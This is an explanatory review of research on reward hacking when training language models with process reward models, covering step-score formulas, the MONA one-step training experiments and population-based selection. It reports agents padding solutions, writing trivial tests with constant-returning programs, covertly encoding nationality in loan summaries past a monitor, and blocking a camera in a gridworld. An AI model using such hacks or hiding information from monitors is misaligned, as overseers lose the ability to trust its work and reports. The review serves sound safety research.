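Suppose a solution has four real steps that score 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, and the model then adds twenty filler steps that score 0.2 each without changing the final answer. The table leaves out C, which is equal in both versions. The last row shows a rule that counts only the lowest step score.

| Formula | Four real steps | With twenty filler steps | Gain from filler |
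|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.75 | 7.75 | +4.00 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.70 |

Summing more than doubles the reward for the padded solution, and the three other formulas remove that gain. Delta alone still gives the model some reason to keep writing, although this isn't visible in the totals. Only the last step loses its score, so the fourth step has a return of C if the solution ends there but 0.90 + C if another step follows. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because a clipped score is never above zero.

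Now suppose the model is choosing its next step. It can restate the problem, which the PRM scores at 0.97, or make a real inference, which the PRM scores at 0.70. Judged by its own score, the restatement wins:

- Delta gives it 0.97 + C, compared with 0.70 + C for the inference.
- Clip gives it 0, compared with −0.10.
- The minimum rule also prefers it, because the inference would lower the solution's minimum from 0.90 to 0.70.

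Only the reward for correctness can reverse this choice. If C is 5 points, the inference has the higher expected reward under Delta when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.27 ÷ 5, or 5.4 percentage points. But if the model can restate the problem first and then make the inference, the reward for correctness doesn't discourage the restatement. Bounding the total stops the model from gaining reward by padding, but it doesn't correct a wrong score.

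### Results for Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues repeated their training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each repair. They measured accuracy on the MATH test problems both when the model always chose the most likely next token and when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
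| Correct answer plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer plus both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

All three versions prevented the collapse that summed step scores had caused, but they improved only slightly on checking answers alone, by at most 0.86 points on the first measure. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On the same measure, four scored 0.22 to 0.68 points higher than with checked answers alone, and one scored 0.42 points lower.

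Some simpler fixes failed before any training. Gao and colleagues divided the step scores by the number of steps, then tested this by repeating the last sentence of a correct solution several times. With enough repetitions, the padded solution again received a higher return than the original.

Averaging penalizes low-scoring filler. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that use a computer, averages the step scores so that length alone doesn't increase the reward. In the example above, filler would lower the average from 0.94 to 0.32. But adding twenty restatements scored at 0.97 to the original steps would raise the average to 0.96, and Rahman and colleagues saw a model do much the same when it split simple arithmetic into many easy steps. SeekJudge also gives every step in a run the same training signal, so the score of a late step affects the signal for the first one.

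### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame summation itself for most of the gaming. When developers use a PRM to pick the best of several finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score. Training on the sum therefore asks for something different from what the PRM is good at. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, the return from step k is

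Gₖ = p_w if k ≤ w

Gₖ = 0 if k > w

The steps up to and including the worst one share its score, and the steps after it get nothing. To avoid rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule. They multiply each score pᵢ by the weight

exp(−pᵢ/T) / [exp(−p₁/T) + … + exp(−pₙ/T)]

and then add the results up as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. With their setting of T = 0.1, the four real steps in the example total 0.93, close to the true minimum of 0.90, and the padded solution totals 0.20.

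PURE doesn't shorten the horizon, because a bad step lowers the return of every step before it. In the padded example, the four good steps would get a credit of 0.20 because of filler the model wrote later. This can be useful when an early step leads to a later mistake. Cheng and colleagues compare summing with the minimum rule on a nine-step solution that opens with planning and then goes wrong in its calculations. Summing reinforced the planning, but the minimum rule made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

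The policies trained on about 8,000 problems. One version used only the PRM, one used only checked answers, and one used the PRM on every problem plus checked answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Checked answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
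| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, so changing the formula made a large difference. The PRM-based runs also needed about 30% as many training steps as the run with checked answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, MATH-500.

The 49.3% is doubtful, however, because the five benchmark scores that Cheng and colleagues list for that model average 48.3%, the same as for checked answers alone. Either the average or one of the scores must be wrong. The combined version's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined version's lead is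 more consistent on Qwen2.5-7B, where it beat checked answers alone on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

These figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen from those saved every 50 steps, so they don't show that the PRM-only version later got worse and eventually gave replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The minimum rule delayed the hacking by about 245 steps but didn't prevent it, so summation wasn't the whole problem.

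Checked answers on a tenth of the problems kept the combined version stable under the minimum rule but did not stabilize the run with summed scores, so the rule and the answers both contributed. Even with both, the run that gave the step scores double weight collapsed into repetition.

### Making the scores add up to a prediction

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what a step score means as well as how training adds the scores up. Their conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to put the solution on a path that can't reach the right answer, given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is

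r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

A step that certainly does no damage earns 0, and every other step loses points. If h is 0.02, the step costs 0.02 points, and if h is 0.3, it costs 0.36. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, so the total for a solution with T steps is

log[(1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))] = log S(T)

where S(T) is the model's estimate of the probability that the whole solution is correct. Padding can't raise this total because no reward is above zero. A restatement with h = 0.03 still looks better than an inference with h = 0.3, unless the inference makes later steps safer.

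Conditional reward modeling still sums step rewards through the end of the solution, so it keeps the long horizon. The rewards from step t onward add up to the log of the chance of success predicted at the end, minus the log of the chance predicted just before step t. Training therefore reinforces a step according to the reward model's score for the whole solution, which makes the method outcome supervision with a learned reward divided among the steps.

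Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy with these conditional rewards and another with an ordinary PRM. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its solutions with repetition. In one example, after working on a sum of nine terms, it wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. The policy trained with conditional rewards stayed stable, even though no checked answers went into its reward.

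| Reward | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% |
| PURE, PRM only | 42.2% |
| PURE plus checked answers | 46.7% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% |
| Conditional rewards plus checked answers | 49.7% |

In this comparison, checked answers raised the average score by 4.5 points for PURE but only 1.1 for conditional rewards. These averages are rough because two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each. On the 2024 exam, conditional rewards scored 43.3% alone and 33.3% with checked answers, a difference of three problems.

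When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, the policy still gamed them and its solutions became very short, which makes sense when every step can only lose points. The conditional model uses the same kind of penalty, so its stability must come partly from how it was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained it to make S(T) high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones, and to locate the first error. A version that kept this model but used 1 − h(t) as the reward also failed. Its solutions became shorter too, which is puzzling because its positive scores should have rewarded extra steps.

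Zhang and colleagues tested how much the labels that mark the first error matter by having a smaller reward model pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Its picks were correct 38.2% of the time without those labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them. The formula was the same in all three cases, so the improvement came from better scores.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

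DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from the reward when all of them are wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and still did on 39.9% after an epoch of training. It uses the PRM only for those problems. When the eight sampled answers include both correct and wrong ones, a gate turns the PRM off and training uses the checked answers.

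When the gate opens, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. It then subtracts the average of these sums across the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a problem equally can't affect training. Padding can still affect training because it can change the sums for one answer and not another. If two wrong answers followed the padding example, the first step would have a sum of 7.75 in the answer with filler and 3.75 in the one without. Both sums exceed the average over all the steps in the two answers, which would be 2.73, so training would reinforce both openings, but the padded one more strongly.

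The gate limits the damage by leaving the PRM out wherever a checked answer can guide training. Agrawal and colleagues tested several formulas with and without the gate. These are the averages for the smaller model on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 24.8% | – |
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
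| Each step's own score | – | 25.3% |
| Sum of the step's score and later ones | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate added about 17 points to the product and 6 to the sum, while the three gated formulas differ by only 2.5 points. Checked answers therefore mattered much more than how the step scores were combined. The paper's claimed 20% improvement over checked answers is an average of the relative gains on each benchmark, but the average score rose by only 3.0 percentage points. Dr. GRPO, another version of GRPO that uses only checked answers, reached 26.6%.

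The row for each step's own score comes close to testing the horizon, because on problems where every answer was wrong, later step scores no longer reinforced earlier steps. This version did slightly worse than the one that summed later scores. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that later steps give extra evidence of whether an earlier step was useful, which smooths out the PRM's mistakes. But the comparison measures only accuracy on small benchmarks and doesn't show which version the policy gamed more. Checked answers also kept their full horizon on all the other problems.

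The product's failure shows again that bounding the total isn't enough. Since no step score is above 1, an extra step can't raise a product. Yet the wrong solutions that fooled the PRM had more steps and more words than the wrong solutions that didn't. The policy evidently learned a style that kept every score high. When Agrawal and colleagues rescored the solutions with a second PRM, the average score for the policy trained on the product fell from 0.508 to 0.033. VeriGate's fell only from 0.201 to 0.142, which suggests it had adapted less to the quirks of one PRM. But in this check both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate's more convincing reasoning had not led to more correct answers.

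Another way to limit the PRM's influence is to phase it out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with GRPO and a fixed weight on its step rewards. After the 30th update, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

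### How much the repairs depend on checked answers

A fix that needs an answer key helps little with the long-range forecasts and open-ended work that led Ought to propose judging steps. The methods differ widely in how much they depend on an answer key, both in the policy's reward and in how developers obtained the step scores.

| Method | Checked results in the policy's reward | Source of the step scores |
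|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | Every problem, worth 5 points each | PRM with labels computed from checked answers |
| PURE, PRM only | None | PRM with human labels |
| PURE, both | A tenth of the problems | PRM with human labels |
| Conditional rewards | None, or added as an extra | Reward model with labels computed from checked answers |
| VeriGate | Every problem | Two existing PRMs |
| Phased-out step rewards | Every task, and nothing else after update 30 | A judge model |

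Answer keys shaped the labels that the reward model for conditional rewards learned from, although the method looks independent in the second column. The PRM-only version of PURE used no answers in its reward, and it was the version that always ended in gaming. Even so, the PRM's annotators had seen the final answers while labeling the steps.

Rahman and colleagues went furthest in doing without an answer key. They had a language model check each solution 16 times and labeled every step by majority vote. A PRM trained on these labels was slightly better at finding errors than one trained on labels from a checker that could see the right answer. They suggest that seeing the answer misled the checker, which tended to approve bad steps in solutions that ended correctly. When they used only the final verdict from this kind of PRM as the reward, along with strict format rules, the policy did better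 than one trained on checked answers.

Voting worked much less well as a direct reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers, training went well for about 150 steps. The policy then learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

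## Experiments that shorten the optimization horizon

The fixes in the previous section changed the step scores or how training combined them. In the MONA experiments, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards the same and changed the horizon. In each of three environments, they trained one agent to maximize its total reward and another to maximize only the reward for its current step. In all three, the agent trained on total reward learned a multi-step hack and the one-step agent didn't.

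These experiments are the most direct evidence that the horizon matters separately from how often a model gets a score. But they used small tasks built to make multi-step hacks possible, and in one task the one-step agent sometimes cheated within a single step. Developers can also unintentionally reintroduce a longer horizon by selecting among several one-step learners.

The change to the training code is small. The developers collect complete episodes as usual, cut each one into single steps, and treat every step as its own episode.

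### Writing the tests and then the program

In the first environment, the testing task described earlier, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems by writing ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then a program to pass them. The setup represents work whose results developers can't check independently, so they rely on the AI to define success. Farquhar and colleagues had good tests for each problem but used them only to measure the agents' real performance. They trained on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation.

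A fixed copy of Gemini rated the agent's tests. A test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Gemini wasn't instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was then the share of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 points for every character of code.

Across ten runs of each kind, ordinary training produced higher measured reward than one-step training but worse programs, as judged by the good tests. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

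The agents' tests began to differ before the hack was obvious. One task was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent tested this only on single words and an empty string, while the one-step agent also tested it on whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The one-step agent called Python's sorting function. Later the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

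The reward made this hack especially attractive. Length penalties typically take between 0.2 and 1 point off a program's reward, but a program that returns its input has only about 34 characters and loses roughly 0.07. Even an agent able to pass thorough tests could therefore get more reward with easy ones. The test ratings also counted for only a tenth as much as the program's reward, so the ordinary agent would have lost at most 0.1 points if the rater had given trivial tests a zero.

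It is less clear why the one-step agent wrote thorough tests. Under the rating rules, ten copies of a correct trivial test should get full marks. When Filan raised this, Lindner answered that the rater probably favored comprehensive tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He also thought that the model didn't tend to write trivial tests initially, and that one-step training didn't push it to start. The team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

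A rater that checked only correctness might even have favored easy tests, because they are easier to get right. In the capitalization problem, one of the one-step agent's more ambitious tests expected the output "ThiS Is A TesT String", which wrongly leaves the "s" in "Is" lowercase. Test quality under one-step training therefore depended on the rater and the model's existing habits.

### Cheating within the second step

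The one-step agent sometimes used this task's single-step hack, a program that just returns the expected answer to each test. Lindner told Filan that the hack appeared more often under ordinary training, though he didn't explain why, and that the team used the length penalty to prevent it.

The penalty works because special cases make the program longer. Ten of them at 40 characters each would lower the score by 0.8 points, most of what the program can get. But the same penalty encourages the two-step hack, since ten identical tests need only one short answer. A patch for a single-step hack can therefore increase the reward for a multi-step hack if training credits the choice of tests with the smaller penalty that results. One-step training doesn't, so developers can add such a patch without changing the reward the agent gets for its tests.

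Gemini had already had so much training on similar programming problems that it had little left to learn, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, but one-step training taught the model nothing new. The improvement in programming therefore shows that one-step training can help a model overcome an instruction to program badly, but not that it can improve a model that is already trying to program well.

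Whether training produced the hack also depended on what the model tended to try. The team found that in early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to game the reward, and both kinds of training led to safe behavior.

### Loan decisions that depended on nationality

The second environment tests whether an agent will hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A second, unchanging copy of the model read the summary and penalized any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality.

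Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality would be useful. They first marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise. They reversed a random 30% of these labels, then made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and the rest English. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the label and lost 1 point if it didn't.

| Basis for the decision | Matches the label | Average reward |
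|---|---|---|
| Whether income exceeds expenses | 70% | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Nationality | 100% | 1.0 |

The developers wanted fair decisions, so the best acceptable score was 0.4. Over five runs each, the one-step agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality. Yet the monitor detected almost nothing in either agent's summaries, and the average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

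To check that nationality was influencing the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed the applicant's nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the label. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would get every decision wrong. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the one-step agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly through its phrasing of the summary and then use that information in its decision.

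The one-step agent did well although nothing rewarded it for including the applicant's finances in the summary. Lindner attributed this to the short applications and the lack of a length limit, which let the agent repeat nearly everything that seemed relevant. He would expect it to perform worse with long applications and short summaries unless the approval also rewarded including useful information.

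Filan pointed out that one-step training removes only the incentive to put traces of nationality in the summary during the first step. The second step still earns more if the agent can detect nationality from traces left there by accident. Lindner agreed that stronger training might teach an agent to do this. He thought it was more likely here than in most tasks, because the agent only has to distinguish between two nationalities, and a summary is unlikely to contain a more complicated message by accident.

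### A monitor that made little difference

An accident during the project cast doubt on the apparent explanation for the loan result, that the agent learned to hide from a monitor that punished it. In one experiment, the team mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality. The result hardly changed, and the ordinary agent still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it indirectly.

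Openly naming the applicant's nationality would have earned more reward in both steps, so the agent hadn't found the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this limited what it tried.

The accident supports the claim that the horizon made the difference. The monitor's score can't explain why the agent hid information, because the agent hid it whether the score was a penalty or a reward. The useful signal came from the loan decision, and ordinary training passed it back to the summary. But the accident also means that the experiment is weak evidence on whether approval guided the agent, because the monitor almost never had anything to flag.

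Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who train against a monitor should avoid optimizing over a full horizon unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. However, the reversed experiment suggests that removing the penalty wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because a model reluctant to say something may learn to convey it indirectly whenever a later reward makes the information useful.

Another check showed that the ordinary agent learned the hack in two stages. The team gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it make the decisions. Early in training, this copy earned nearly as much reward as the agent. The agent had learned to write summaries that would sway almost any reader with Gemini's habits, but had not yet learned to read them in a special way. The gap widened later because the agent also adapted its decisions to its own summaries.

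Farquhar and colleagues call the early version a "single-step" hack because only the summary had to change. The payoff still came from the decision one step later, so one-step training did not reward the hack. Special-casing the tests is different because the cheating and the payoff fall within the same step. The real multi-step coordination that MONA was designed to prevent appeared only later in training.

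### Blocking a camera in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is simple enough to test many horizons. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid and pushes boxes toward a hole, with a limit of 50 moves. It earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 points per move. The developers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects that a box has gone in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box earns as many points as the agent loses in 100 moves, so the hack increases its total reward whenever it has time to complete it.

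Most moves bring no immediate reward, so the one-step agent also needed approval. Farquhar and colleagues based each move's approval on how well a policy that pushes in only one box could do afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that never goes back for a second box, so that move received no extra approval.

They then calculated the best behavior for horizons from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, short horizons led to the intended behavior and longer ones led to the hack. The switch happened at shorter horizons from some starting positions than from others. Lindner told Filan that the hack appears once the horizon is long enough to include both the first preparatory move and the reward it leads to.

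In a version with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent hacked. This suggests developers could sometimes safely use a horizon of several steps. But Farquhar and colleagues note that developers won't know in advance how complicated the easiest hack is, so they would have to estimate cautiously.

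Mistakes in the approval made the shortest horizons work less well. When the team added random noise to the approval scores, a one-step agent failed at the task more often, and a longer horizon helped it compensate. Lindner recalled that about 5 to 15 steps still gave good behavior. With very noisy approval, however, agents avoided the hack less reliably than with no approval at all.

Lindner was surprised that noise did so little damage, but he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A random mistake is unlikely to reward the moves that prepare a hack. An overseer who consistently overrates those moves would be more dangerous, as Ngo had argued about shared mistakes, but the experiment didn't include one.

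The team also trained neural networks in the gridworld with PPO, ten times for each horizon. Heath reports the final results from the data DeepMind released.

| Behavior at the end of training | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and pushed in extra boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The difference is very large, but the shorter horizon may not be its only cause. The MONA paper describes adding approval as part of the method and doesn't specify whether the ordinary PPO agent received it too. The language tasks isolate the effect of the horizon better because both agents' rewards already included the step scores.

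A further PPO experiment tested whether one-step training works by changing what the agent tries or what it is rewarded for. If it only kept the agent from discovering the hack, it should fail on an agent that already hacks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore started from a policy that always blocked the camera. One-step training removed the behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. They show the run with the highest measured reward out of three, but all three were similar, and this selection would, if anything, favor a run that kept hacking.

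### Small tasks and little follow-up

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, taking turns to win at very low prices. They expected one-step training, which here meant learning from one auction at a time, to leave the agents competing.

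Both the one-step agents and the ordinary ones competed. The ordinary agents experimented with sharing their limits and earned more when they did, but they never settled into collusion. The team attributes this to the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes. The result doesn't count against one-step training, since there was no hack to prevent. It does show that ordinary training can fail to find a multi-step hack even when the agents have an incentive to use it and have already tried parts of it.

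The environments that worked were designed to bring out reward hacking, so they are suitable for comparing incentives but not for estimating how often such hacks occur. Both language tasks had only two steps, and the gridworld involved no language. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations and started with far more complex versions of the coding task. At the time, language models explored too poorly in long tasks for any reinforcement learning to work well. By June 2025, he expected such experiments to be much easier.

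The experiments also can't show how much useful ability an agent would lose through one-step training. In both language tasks, the measured reward was wrong by design, so an agent that pursued it less closely could do better by the developers' real standard. With an accurate reward, the ordinary agent's extra points would have been real improvements. Lindner accepted that the paper hadn't really shown this trade-off.

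For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected it to lower the measured reward, and they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers couldn't trust the monitor to catch them. The advice depends on how capable those systems were and how well people could check their work, so it doesn't automatically apply to the much stronger agents of late 2026.

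When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, they usually optimize one response at a time, so the horizon is already one step. Lindner described this as basically MONA already. Counting this training gives the method a much larger track record than three small environments, though mostly in conversations where one response does little to set up a later reward. Sycophancy persists under this kind of training, as expected, because it is a single-step hack.

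Interest in MONA has grown faster than the evidence about it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes agents that game their evaluators over many steps and names MONA as a way to address deception by agents. MONA should matter most in those settings, but Lindner's team couldn't train in them.

In a 2026 follow-up, Heath repackaged the code for Camera Dropbox, the only environment whose code DeepMind had released. He reproduced the value calculations and tried horizons of one and four steps with several kinds of approval, including learned ones. No agent trained with learned approval went back to systematic hacking, but most failed at the task. The training runs had between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Agents that can't push even one box into the hole are unable to push in two,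 so these pilots provide little evidence about whether a short horizon kept the agents safe.

### Selecting among one-step learners

One-step training determines how each update treats later rewards, but it doesn't control how developers choose among trained models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether that choice can restore the incentives that one-step training removes. They used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

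One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, a learner should ignore the next reward and defect.

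Learners trained with a simple policy-gradient method almost always defected. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's updates still ignored later rewards. This outer loop compared learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. A learner that had been cooperating reached that step in a better position, so the loop tended to copy it.

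Cooperation emerged even when the loop selected learners after every step, so a longer time span can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so collects the higher reward.

The same effect appeared without any outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with a discount factor of 0. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But a learner usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for defecting comes mostly from defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0.

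This confusion arises because the learner can't see its previous move. If it could, it would learn that defecting earns more reward whichever move it made before. The agents in MONA's programming task do see the tests they wrote, so this problem is less likely there. Agents in the real world often can't see everything their earlier actions changed, such as a user's opinions, so a discount factor of 0 may not be enough for them.

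Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict what users will click. Recommending an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and faster. This additional change appeared only once a recommender was more than 60% accurate, which suggests that tests on weak learners may not reveal an incentive that stronger ones will act on.

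As a remedy, the team moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the benefits of its moves. This brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% in some small populations. The remedy didn't work well in the news simulation.

A developer who trains several one-step models and keeps the one with the highest total reward is applying a weaker form of the same selection. In MONA's programming task, this would favor whichever model happened to write the easiest tests. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper doesn't rule this out, because it covers the incentives within a one-step objective, not a later choice among trained models. Developers could avoid the problem by comparing the models on good independent tests, but the programming task represents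 work where they don't have such tests.

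## Experiments that change where the approval comes from

One-step training keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, but only if a step's score doesn't already include those rewards. Scores often do include them, because the easiest way to score a step is to check whether work that continues from it succeeds. When developers compute approval this way, the critics are right that it is outcome supervision. The objection is weaker when an overseer judges the step itself, and a few experiments show how much this difference matters.

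### Step labels computed from results

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the labeling method that many later projects have followed. It defines a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a second model, the completer, takes the problem and the solution so far and finishes the solution eight times. Software then compares the eight answers with the answer key. The "soft" label is the share of answers that are right, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels. Gao and colleagues used the same rule, at least one success in eight, for the PRM that their model exploited with one-word steps and an emoji.

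Neither label measures whether the step is true. If the completer reaches the right answer from a certain step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and the step is labelled "correct", is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. That chance is the same whether the step is a false sum that the completer occasionally corrects or a sound first step in a problem that is too hard for it.

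With four attempts, the chance would be 34%. Extra attempts therefore lead to the approval of more sound steps, but also more false ones. This may explain why, when Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four completions but less often with more. The labels were also much worse when the completer hadn't trained on the problems it was completing, another sign that they partly measure the completer.

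Later work examines these errors more closely. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that among the steps labeled correct, the labels are least reliable for those with the fewest successful completions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that the labels depend heavily on which model writes the completions, and that models that reflect on their work make the labels too generous. In the pencil problem, if the completer follows "36 × 0.50 = 16" with "Wait, that's 18", the false step counts as a success. A completer that always recovered from errors would cause every step to be labeled correct, so a better completer doesn't always produce better hard labels.

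The labels can still help a model learn. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with their PRM, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. But the PRM's gain came from more detailed information about outcomes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly notes that the method removes the human annotation of steps but still depends on the final answer.

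### Completions compared with judgments of the step

The most useful comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from completions, from a judge model that read each step, and from people. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, where the F1 score is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and sound solutions. They also had each PRM choose one of eight solutions, and scored the choice only on its final answer.

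| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them. Qwen's completion labels were the best for choosing solutions with the right answer, but the differences were small. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any PRM, at 66.2%. The human labels also belong to a different set of solutions, so the fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, where the solutions were the same and only the source of the labels changed.

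The results depended heavily on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's completion labels had the highest F1 of the four, 74.0. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, its F1 was 19.8, compared with 36.1 for the judge-trained PRM and 44.3 for the human-trained one. It accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions there, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 95.4%. A likely reason is that a completer usually finishes an easy problem from a sound step, so eight failures suggest an error, but on a hard problem it may fail eight times even when the step is sound.

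The clearest test used solutions that reach the right answer through a false step, like the one with canceling errors in the pencil problem. On 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels detected the error 1.2% of the time, while a PRM built from the same starting model but trained on human labels detected it 28.2% of the time. Neither result is good, but the first PRM almost never detected the kind of error that process supervision is supposed to catch.

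Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Training on labels from completions produces a value model, even if its developers call it a PRM. The best way to use these models to choose among solutions fits this explanation. For PRMs trained on completions, the last step's score was the best guide to a whole solution, since that prediction uses the most information. For PRMs trained on judgments, the lowest step score or the product of the step scores worked better.

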